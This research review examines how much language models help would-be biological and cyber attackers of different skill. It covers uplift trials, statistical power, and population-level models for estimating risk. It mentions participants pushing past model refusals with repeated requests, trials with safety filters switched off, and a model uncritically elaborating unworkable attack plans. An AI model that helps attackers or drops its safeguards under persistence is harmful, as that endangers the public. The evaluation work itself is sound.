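Another limitation of the regression is that it lets the offender's effect differ between crimes but not between models. If one model gave more help to beginners and another gave more to organised groups, the two effects could cancel out, leaving an average close to zero. The study therefore can't show whether the model that is safer with one adversary is riskier with another, and that possibility is one of the main reasons to test adversaries separately.

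The second interpretation seems stronger, though AISI says that uncensored models are widely available. If beginners can find and run them as easily as experts can, the choice of model is a weak sign of skill, and part of the two-point difference disappears. The study is good evidence that describing a different offender in a prompt changes the reply very little, but weak evidence about how much different offenders would gain.

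### A test that would settle the question

Some other limits of the study affect both interpretations. It had no human users, so nobody tried to use the replies. The abstract refers to a standard web search baseline, but Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured one and relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find. The study covered only text, although much reported AI fraud uses synthetic images and video.

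The models are also old, with the newest dating from 2025. The researchers say scores of 5 and 6 were rare because they required autonomous work that the models couldn't do. AISI's results on Zero Energy show that this explanation no longer holds for the leading models, at least in hacking, so the 88.5% figure may no longer apply.

The researchers could first add a term to their regression that lets the effect of the offender differ between models, which would need no new data. They could then run a second version of the test in which each offender type has its own combination of model, budget and number of attempts, and a language model playing the offender writes each new prompt in response to the last reply. These combinations would have to be based on evidence about real offenders, or the result would just reflect the researchers' assumptions.

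In a decisive test, researchers would recruit people with low and high technical skill and give them a harmless task that requires the same abilities as the crime. They would randomly assign the members of each group to one of three conditions: web search only, search plus a model chosen by the researchers, or search plus any model the participant could find within a fixed budget. Experts would grade the finished work without knowing who had produced it.

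If the two groups gained about equally, both with the assigned model and with models they chose themselves, the offender's technical skill would matter little, and Mai and colleagues' result would hold outside their fixed prompts. If the groups gained about equally with the assigned model but differently with models they chose, skill would matter mainly through the choice of tools. If they gained differently with the assigned model, that would show that some people are better at using it or have more to gain from it.

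The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Estimating the difference between two groups' uplift takes about four times as many people as estimating a single uplift with the same precision, even before adding the third condition. A small trial could easily fail to detect a large difference in uplift between beginners and experts.

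## Uplift studies: how much models help people of different skill

In an uplift trial, volunteers of similar skill are randomly assigned to attempt the same task with or without access to the model. People who choose to use a model may already differ from those who don't, for example by being keener or better with computers. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, more reliably in larger groups. The resulting estimate of uplift applies only to that kind of person, that task and that model.

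The best-known early trials were in biology. In 2024, a RAND study had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Judges found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans, meaning any difference could be due to chance. The same year, OpenAI gave written biology tasks to 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but these gains were not statistically significant either. Neither study tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

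### A laboratory trial and a written one

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

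The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes, the estimate is imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data roughly fit any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

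The result is more informative in percentage points, where a rough calculation from the same counts gives a range of about −9 to +6. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted an uplift of 15 points, from 12% success without models to 27% with them, and the trial is good evidence against an effect that large. But it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

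Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

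*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written tasks. This Zhang is not the author of the six-attribute taxonomy. The team, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions and computer tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task, either with or without models.

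In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is about 3.4 times as high, or 12 percentage points of uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices did better with models than without on seven of the eight sets.

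The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because every participant was given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of the models' value on such tasks comes from finding the right source, and an adversary who already has it would gain little from a model.

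### Why the two results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Practical laboratory work | Written questions and computer tasks |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Definition of a novice | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Little or no experience of complex biology experiments, by their own account |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in all | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
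| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same models |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | About 17% |

Model generation explains little of the difference, because both groups of participants used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group also had access to GPT-5 for the last part of the trial.

The laboratory trial's low power is a better explanation, but probably not a complete one. If accuracy without models was 5%, the interval that Zhang and colleagues report means that models made a right answer 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the equivalent ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. The two intervals barely overlap, so the same true effect is unlikely to have produced both results.

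The novices also had different backgrounds. Half of those in the laboratory came from biological fields, while the ten who answered most of the written questions had studied subjects such as English and philosophy. People who knew less biology may have had more to gain from a model's explanations. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that uplift on the cell-growing task varied with earlier experience of biology, but 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale, so there was little variation in experience to study.

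The length of the laboratory trial probably reduced the uplift. The internet group had eight weeks to catch up, and many of them did on the cell-growing task. A trial of only a few weeks might have shown a wider gap.

The most important difference is likely to be the task. A participant can copy a model's answer to a written question, and copying would often have raised their score. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 0.253, while the best model working alone scored 0.492. In the laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups there rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. The models also made frequent mistakes on the DNA assembly task, and a beginner is unlikely to spot them.

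Both results could be right under these explanations. A model can greatly improve what a novice writes down but add little to their chance of finishing a practical project if the hard part comes after the writing.

### Trials with experts

Zhang and colleagues also compared their novices with experts. On a test of practical virology questions, the average scores were as follows.

| | Without models | With models |
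|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Experts | 0.222 | Not tested |

Novices with models beat experts without them on this test, and on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. This doesn't show that novices gain more from models, because there are no scores for experts with models. If the experts had scored above 0.448 with a model, their uplift would have been larger than the novices'. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and they weren't randomised alongside the novices.

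Anthropic has run trials with more highly trained people. For the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Any one of these errors would ruin the whole procedure.

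| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two critical failures. The model made about as many critical errors alone, so the biologists do not seem to have added much to its work. Groups of about ten are small enough to produce odd results, such as the newer Opus 4.6 appearing to help less than Opus 4.5. The schedule may also have affected the results, because earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days and later ones over three.

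In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they noted that the model elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. An expert would be more likely to discard such ideas early. Recognised experts who tested the model separately said it helps most where the user knows least, which would favour novices. One of them cautioned that the model might only seem to work this way because people can't see its mistakes outside their own field.

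Even an expert can fail to carry out a written protocol, and none of these trials tested experts in the laboratory. Experts might complete a sound protocol where novices would fail, so the practical uplift for experts could be larger than the uplift measured in these trials. It could also be smaller, if experts could have written the protocol themselves with a little more time.

### Hacking trials across skill levels

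Cyber security allows a more direct comparison, because the same volunteers can attempt a realistic attack on a practice network. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports such a trial, run at RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with access to AI, attempted three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. They ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cyber security.

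On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These results suggest that AI narrows the gap between the two groups, but the speed differences and the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so it is unclear which group gains more on them.

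The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as help with "onboarding", some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that 89.6% of their participants with models had difficulty with safeguards. They treat this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because many of the exam-style questions may never have triggered a safeguard.

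Results from a hacking competition were more mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the organiser Hack The Box's results for 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks. But the best teams gained less when measured by share of challenges solved, where the advantage with AI was 3.2 times across all active teams and only 1.7 times among the top 5%.

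Teams in the competition chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, and those that used it may have been better organised. The skill levels also seem to come from the teams' rankings in the competition, which AI could have changed. A beginner team that reached the top 5% because of AI would count as elite. To avoid this, researchers have to measure skill before anyone uses the model.

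| Comparison | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 biology study: gain in accuracy, out of ten | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Aguirre and colleagues: gain in completing the easiest attack | 18 points | 5 points |
| IT Brief New Zealand: solve rate with AI, relative to teams without | 3.2 times (all active teams) | 1.7 times (top 5%) |

Even with perfect data, whether novices or experts gain more from a model can depend on the scale. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 40% to 50%. Novices gain more in relative terms, because their rate doubles while the experts' rises by a quarter, but experts gain twice as many percentage points. An evaluator estimating how many attacks will succeed needs percentage points, because they give the number of extra successes per hundred attempts. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results.

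### Why comparing groups takes four times as many people

Aguirre and colleagues found a 13-point difference between novices and technical participants. This would matter a great deal if it were real, but their trial was too small to tell, for a reason that applies to every actor-centred comparison.

Suppose a balanced design has N participants in four equal groups: novices with and without the model, and experts with and without it. The outcome has standard deviation σ within each group, which measures how much individuals vary. Each group has N/4 people, so the variance of its average is σ² ÷ (N/4), or 4σ²/N.

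The average uplift is half the sum of the two uplifts:

½ × [(novices with − novices without) + (experts with − experts without)]

It combines four group averages, each multiplied by a half. Halving an average quarters its variance, so the total variance is 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of this, 2σ/√N.

The difference in uplift is one uplift minus the other:

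(novices with − novices without) − (experts with − experts without)

The difference in uplift uses the same four averages without halving them. Its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average uplift. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, researchers need four times as many people to detect a difference in uplift as to detect an average uplift of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average, they need 16 times as many.

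If the hacking trial's 157 participants were split evenly into four groups, and between 20% and 50% of people complete the task, the standard error of the average uplift would be roughly 6 to 8 points. The standard error of the difference in uplift would be roughly 13 to 16 points, so the observed difference of 13 points would be no more than about one standard error, and chance could easily produce it. A trial would need roughly 1,200 to 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

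Few uplift studies are large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and contributed to the trial. Most of the cost was fixed, so quadrupling the number of participants would not quadruple it. But METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

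Researchers could use far fewer participants by having each person do one task with the model and a similar task without it. Comparing each person's two results removes much of the variation between people. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in uplift between skill groups falls from 4σ/√N to 2σ/√N, so the trial needs only a quarter as many people, though each does twice the work. However, people may learn from the model and use what they learned in the task without it. Half the participants should therefore start with the model and half without, and the tasks should share little that people could carry from one to the other.

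Measuring partial progress also helps. In the laboratory trial, so few participants finished that a yes-or-no result discarded most of what they had achieved, whereas the tracked steps showed where they had stopped. But step counts can mislead if the last step stops nearly everybody. Researchers who can run only a small trial should at least follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* and state which effects the trial was too small to detect.

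### Volunteers in place of adversaries

A larger trial estimates uplift more precisely for its participants, but they may still be poor substitutes for the adversary. Paskov and colleagues group the difficulties practitioners described into nine categories, one of which is that researchers cannot recruit malicious people. Researchers instead use students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

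Participants' weaker motivation could bias the results in either direction. A determined adversary might work harder to get useful answers from a model, but would also get further without one. The onboarding effect in the hacking trial suggests an overestimate for some adversaries, because if part of the benefit was encouragement to continue, someone already determined to continue would gain less. Paying participants is a partial remedy. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Zhang and colleagues paid most people who did the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

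The volunteers' working conditions also imply a particular type of adversary. Those in the laboratory trial had full equipment and a stock of materials for eight weeks, but could not post on forums or ask anyone for help. In the six-attribute taxonomy, they were roughly P1–P2, C1, I2 and T4, meaning that they had little knowledge and worked alone for more than a month in someone else's laboratory. A real beginner would have to find a laboratory, but could try to get advice from other people. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project.

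Skill with AI is another source of mismatch. All the laboratory volunteers had four hours of training with language models, yet 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also tried models that use video and voice, but found that their less polished interfaces caused other problems. Better use of the models might have raised the uplift, though people who used them more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Heavy users may have turned to the models because they were struggling, so this comparison is weak evidence about what training could achieve.

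On written tasks, evaluators can check whether participants are using a model well simply by running the model alone. If the model alone does better than the people using it, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' study, the measured uplift understates what an adversary could get by trusting the model more. But the adversary would have to know when to trust it, and participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without.

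A trial can also underestimate uplift if members of the control group secretly use AI or see AI-written summaries in search results. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of the model, the measured uplift is only (1 − c) times the true uplift. With c = 30%, an uplift of 10 points would be measured as 7. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, and only four of the 76 people in their internet group later admitted to occasional AI use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

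Participants also inevitably know whether they have a model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Over the weeks in the laboratory, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it had helped.

A trial also covers only the route to harm that its designers chose. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. This limits negative results more than positive ones, since large uplift on a single route is enough to cause concern.

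### How soon a result goes out of date

Models can change during a trial. METR counts four new leading models released during the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants the new models from their three chosen companies as they came out, so the trial measured access to a changing set of tools. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that refused more requests after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version.

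The hacking trial's results went out of date especially quickly. After it ended, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, software that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Using two models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost all the human participants had failed to solve, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, though a person sometimes had to step in when a process froze. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published their finding of limited uplift on 28 May 2026, it no longer applied to the best publicly available tools.

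That retest had no novice volunteers, so it did not measure uplift, but it does suggest how the gap between novices and experts could change. Once software can do the whole job, anyone able to start it will nearly always succeed, so their uplift approaches 100% minus their success rate without it. That is up to 95 points for someone who would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, but at most 20 for someone with an 80% success rate. The hacking trial gave weak evidence that novices gain more, and this difference may become much clearer for tasks that need no hands-on work.

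No one has run a comparable retest in the biology laboratory, but the models have also advanced since the earlier work. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced adversaries with chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's judgement based on many kinds of test, and it concerns a different adversary from the novices of 2025. When MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that most of the decision still depended on tests with human experts and non-experts. Evaluators have not found an automated substitute for these participants.

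METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. This would suit models that a company can still restrict after release, but it would be less useful for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if a trial finds a problem six months later.

Repeated trials also need a stable point of comparison. If each new trial compares the latest model with last year's, each increase in uplift may look small while the total grows large, which one of the practitioners called a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic avoids this in its biological tests by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline works for tracking how much AI has changed since then, but it doesn't measure how much one more release would help an adversary who already has a recent open-weight model. A trial could measure both by including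 two control groups, one with no AI and one with the best model that anyone can download, but it would need still more participants.

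## From the help one actor gets to the risk from all actors

To turn one group's uplift into a risk, an evaluator also needs to know how many such people there are, how many of them would try, and how much damage a success would do. The harm that a model adds is a sum over types of actor:

added harm = sum of N × (q1 × p1 − q0 × p0) × L

N is the number of actors of one type, q is the share of them who try, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the loss from each success. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values without and with the model. Uplift, p1 − p0, is only part of the expression in brackets.

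In this invented example, every success causes a loss of 1.

| | 10,000 novices | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who try | 1% (100 people) | 10% (10 people) |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 40% |
| Uplift | 0.9 points | 10 points |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Expected successes with the model | 1.0 | 4.0 |
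| Added harm | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The experts' uplift is 11 times the novices', but the two groups add about the same harm because ten times as many novices try.

Suppose the model also encourages people to try, and the share of novices who do so doubles to 2%. Two hundred attempts at a 1% success rate give 2.0 expected successes, so the novices' added harm rises from 0.9 to 1.9. More than half of that comes from people who would not otherwise have tried. An uplift trial can't measure this effect because researchers recruit everyone in it to attempt the task. If the experts' share doubled instead, their added harm would rise from 1.0 with uplift alone to 5.0.

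### Which terms anyone has measured

Trials and automated tests measure p, at least approximately. The other terms rest mostly on records and judgement.

N is fairly easy to estimate when training defines the actor type, because graduates are counted. Criminals are harder to count. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers don't publish their numbers, costs or failed campaigns, that victims often keep quiet, and that sources give widely different values for the same statistic. The share who try, q, is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what people want and how they judge their chances.

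Past incidents give some idea of L, but a short record can be badly misleading if a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose 99% of attacks do 1 unit of damage and 1% do 1,000, so the average is about 11. A record of 20 attacks has an 82% chance of containing no large one, and an analyst using that record would estimate the average at 1.

### Whether attackers would bother

A technique can work well and still attract almost no attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give an example from image recognition. Over about a decade, researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs mathematically altered so that a system misreads them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious actor using the technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods,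 such as wearing a mask.

They therefore want evaluators to consider adoption and impact as well as capability. Adoption depends on whether the model cuts costs, lets an attacker reach many victims at once, needs little expertise and helps attackers evade defences. Impact depends on who would adopt the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

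Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study looked at chat assistants that answer a hacker's everyday technical questions. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests based on ATT&CK techniques and tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on them. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Despite the high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate. The help speeds up people who already know what to ask, but it doesn't greatly increase the scale of attacks or enable a complete novice to carry one out.

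That judgement was about the chat assistants of early 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automation and easier access would change it, and by 2026 agents like those Sperisen and colleagues tested had done so.

A more lasting problem is that the scheme has no rule for combining its seven factors, so another analyst could accept every observation in the case study and still call the risk high. The factors can also be an unreliable guide to q, as phishing shows. Language models write fluent emails cheaply and for anyone, so adoption should have been quick. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count fell suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Perhaps the difficulty of writing emails was never what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and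 Swanda also allow that adoption may have been slow.

### What an attack costs

Cost is easier to study than intention, and it affects q directly when the attacker wants money. Suppose a fraud costs $20 per attempt and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. The average return is $10, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attempt it. If a model cuts the cost to $5, the same fraud makes an average profit of $5 per attempt. Many more people now have a reason to try, but a trial that measured only success would find no uplift, because the chance of success hasn't changed.

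*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that stages of an attack that used to require a lot of money, time or skill will require far less. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track a basket of goods to measure inflation. Their basket holds seven kinds of attack, which they chose after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

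For each kind of attack, they used incident records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest or most expensive for the attacker. Finding them matters because even a large reduction in the work at a minor stage has little effect on the total. If a model removes 90% of the work from a stage that takes 5% of the total effort, the total falls by only 4.5%, whereas halving the work at a stage that takes 60% reduces the total by 30%.

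Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that required the bottleneck skills, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% on exploiting software flaws. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. The method would work on any later model, though these scores are now out of date.

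The share of challenges a model solves is only an indirect sign of how much money or time an attacker would save. Even an exact figure for the savings would not show how many more people would attack if it took less money or time. The economic argument also fits fraud and ransomware better than terrorism, where the attacker isn't seeking a profit.

### What observed use adds

Records of misuse are the most direct evidence of who attempts it. Goldstein and Sastry call this evidence "observed use" in their PPOu framework and place it after tests of plausibility and performance. Plausibility tests show whether p1 is above zero, performance tests help show how far p1 is above p0, and observed use gives partial evidence about N and q.

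Goldstein and Sastry want investigators to record what people used the model for, who they were and how often they used it. The users may not be the people evaluators expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing. An evaluation that assumed a Soviet adversary could have measured uplift accurately and still missed the main problem.

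Observed use is also limited as evidence, because undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones and people who ignored one model may adopt the next. Goldstein and Sastry leave open how to combine the three kinds of evidence into an estimate.

### Multiplying the terms

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the organisation SaferAI, do produce such estimates. For each of their nine cyber scenarios, they calculate:

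annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first two terms replace N × q. Keeping them separate distinguishes a model that attracts new criminals from one that lets existing criminals attack more often. Damage can also change, for example if AI helps a gang demand a larger ransom. Because the terms multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in total risk. If a model raised all four by 50%, total risk would be about five times as large (1.5^4), but a trial that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase.

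Baselines came from incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They asked these experts to estimate each term, assuming that the hardest thing a model could do was a particular hacking task from a benchmark. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Software repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

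This required each expert to make about 50 estimates per round for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated the experts with a language model playing five personas.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. None of the four terms consistently accounted for the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but agreement was still weakest on the terms that trials don't measure.

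The simulated experts had the same weakness, but worse. On the one scenario both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, so the totals for those scenarios could be much too low. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk, part of the reduction seems to come from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had.

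Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They acknowledge that it does not link the number of actors to the chance of success, although more people may try as success becomes likelier. In the invented example, this effect doubled the share of novices who tried. The experts could allow for it informally when they estimated the number of actors, but the calculation doesn't require them to.

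Attacks that have never happened provide no usable baseline. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to choose a number with no record to start from. The cyber models also leave out safeguards and most of what defenders might do in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

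### An estimate for lone biological attackers

The closest published match to the population formula is in biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti compares a baseline with a hypothetical future AI that crosses two thresholds. In a trial, it would have to raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and an expert panel would have to rate the attack plans it helped to write as satisfactory. (The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no increase that large among its novices.)

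The table gives Righetti's central estimates. The last column multiplies them together and leaves out the chance that someone stops the attacker.

| Type of person | Number | Share able to make the virus | Of those able, how many try each year | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged | 0.009 → 0.018 |
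| Science, engineering and mathematics graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.002 → 0.040 |

Biologists account for about half of the expected attempts without AI, but less than a tenth with it. Most of the increase comes from the graduates, who are much less skilled but far more numerous. The increase also depends on q, the share who try. If q had stayed the same in the two larger groups, the total would have risen by 0.087 attempts a year instead of 0.173. About half of the estimated increase therefore depends on a judgement about motivation that no laboratory trial could check.

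Righetti's full model also covers the chance of being stopped and the chance that an outbreak spreads. In the model, the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% without the AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it.

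### Actors too rare to count

One could object that these estimates should not be given as numbers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred.

History can't settle the matter either, because 50 years without an attack would be unsurprising whether the annual chance is 0.15% or 1.0%. The probability of such a run is about 93% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are better than words such as "significantly" because they can turn out wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and damage stays flat, something needs fixing. That check works for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but a forecast of one attack per century may never be tested.

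A range at least shows how uncertain an estimate is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best methods. One approach it describes is to write down the assumptions and sort risks into broad bands instead of giving a single probability. A wide band can still support a decision if all of it lies on one side of the acceptable limit.

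The ratio between two estimates can also be fairly certain even when their ranges overlap. If there are ten times as many willing attackers as Righetti assumes, both annual probabilities are roughly ten times too low, but the AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. The ratio is therefore safer to use than either probability alone, though it won't help a developer whose limit is a number of deaths.

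Better elicitation is another answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence and people who can interpret test results, with training in calibration and a structured way of bringing out disagreement. The evidence that this produces accurate numbers is thin. To check their method, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. But they tested only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents to draw on. In the larger cyber study, one expert gave an estimate of AI-assisted risk three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had success rates below 50%. Elicited numbers are still useful as a record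 of what informed people believe and where they disagree.

The most radical reply is to stop averaging. An evaluator can choose the most dangerous credible adversary, assume they will try, and ask whether the model raises their chance of success past an acceptable limit. N and q then drop out of the calculation. The design basis threat for nuclear plants works roughly this way. Jackson and colleagues describe a related tradition, behind the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which holds that some risks call for prohibition and not just careful management.

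Testing only the worst case can still miss much of the total, such as the 1.9 from the encouraged novices in the invented example. Evaluators can also always imagine a worse adversary, and deciding which adversaries are credible brings back some of the guesswork about N and q.

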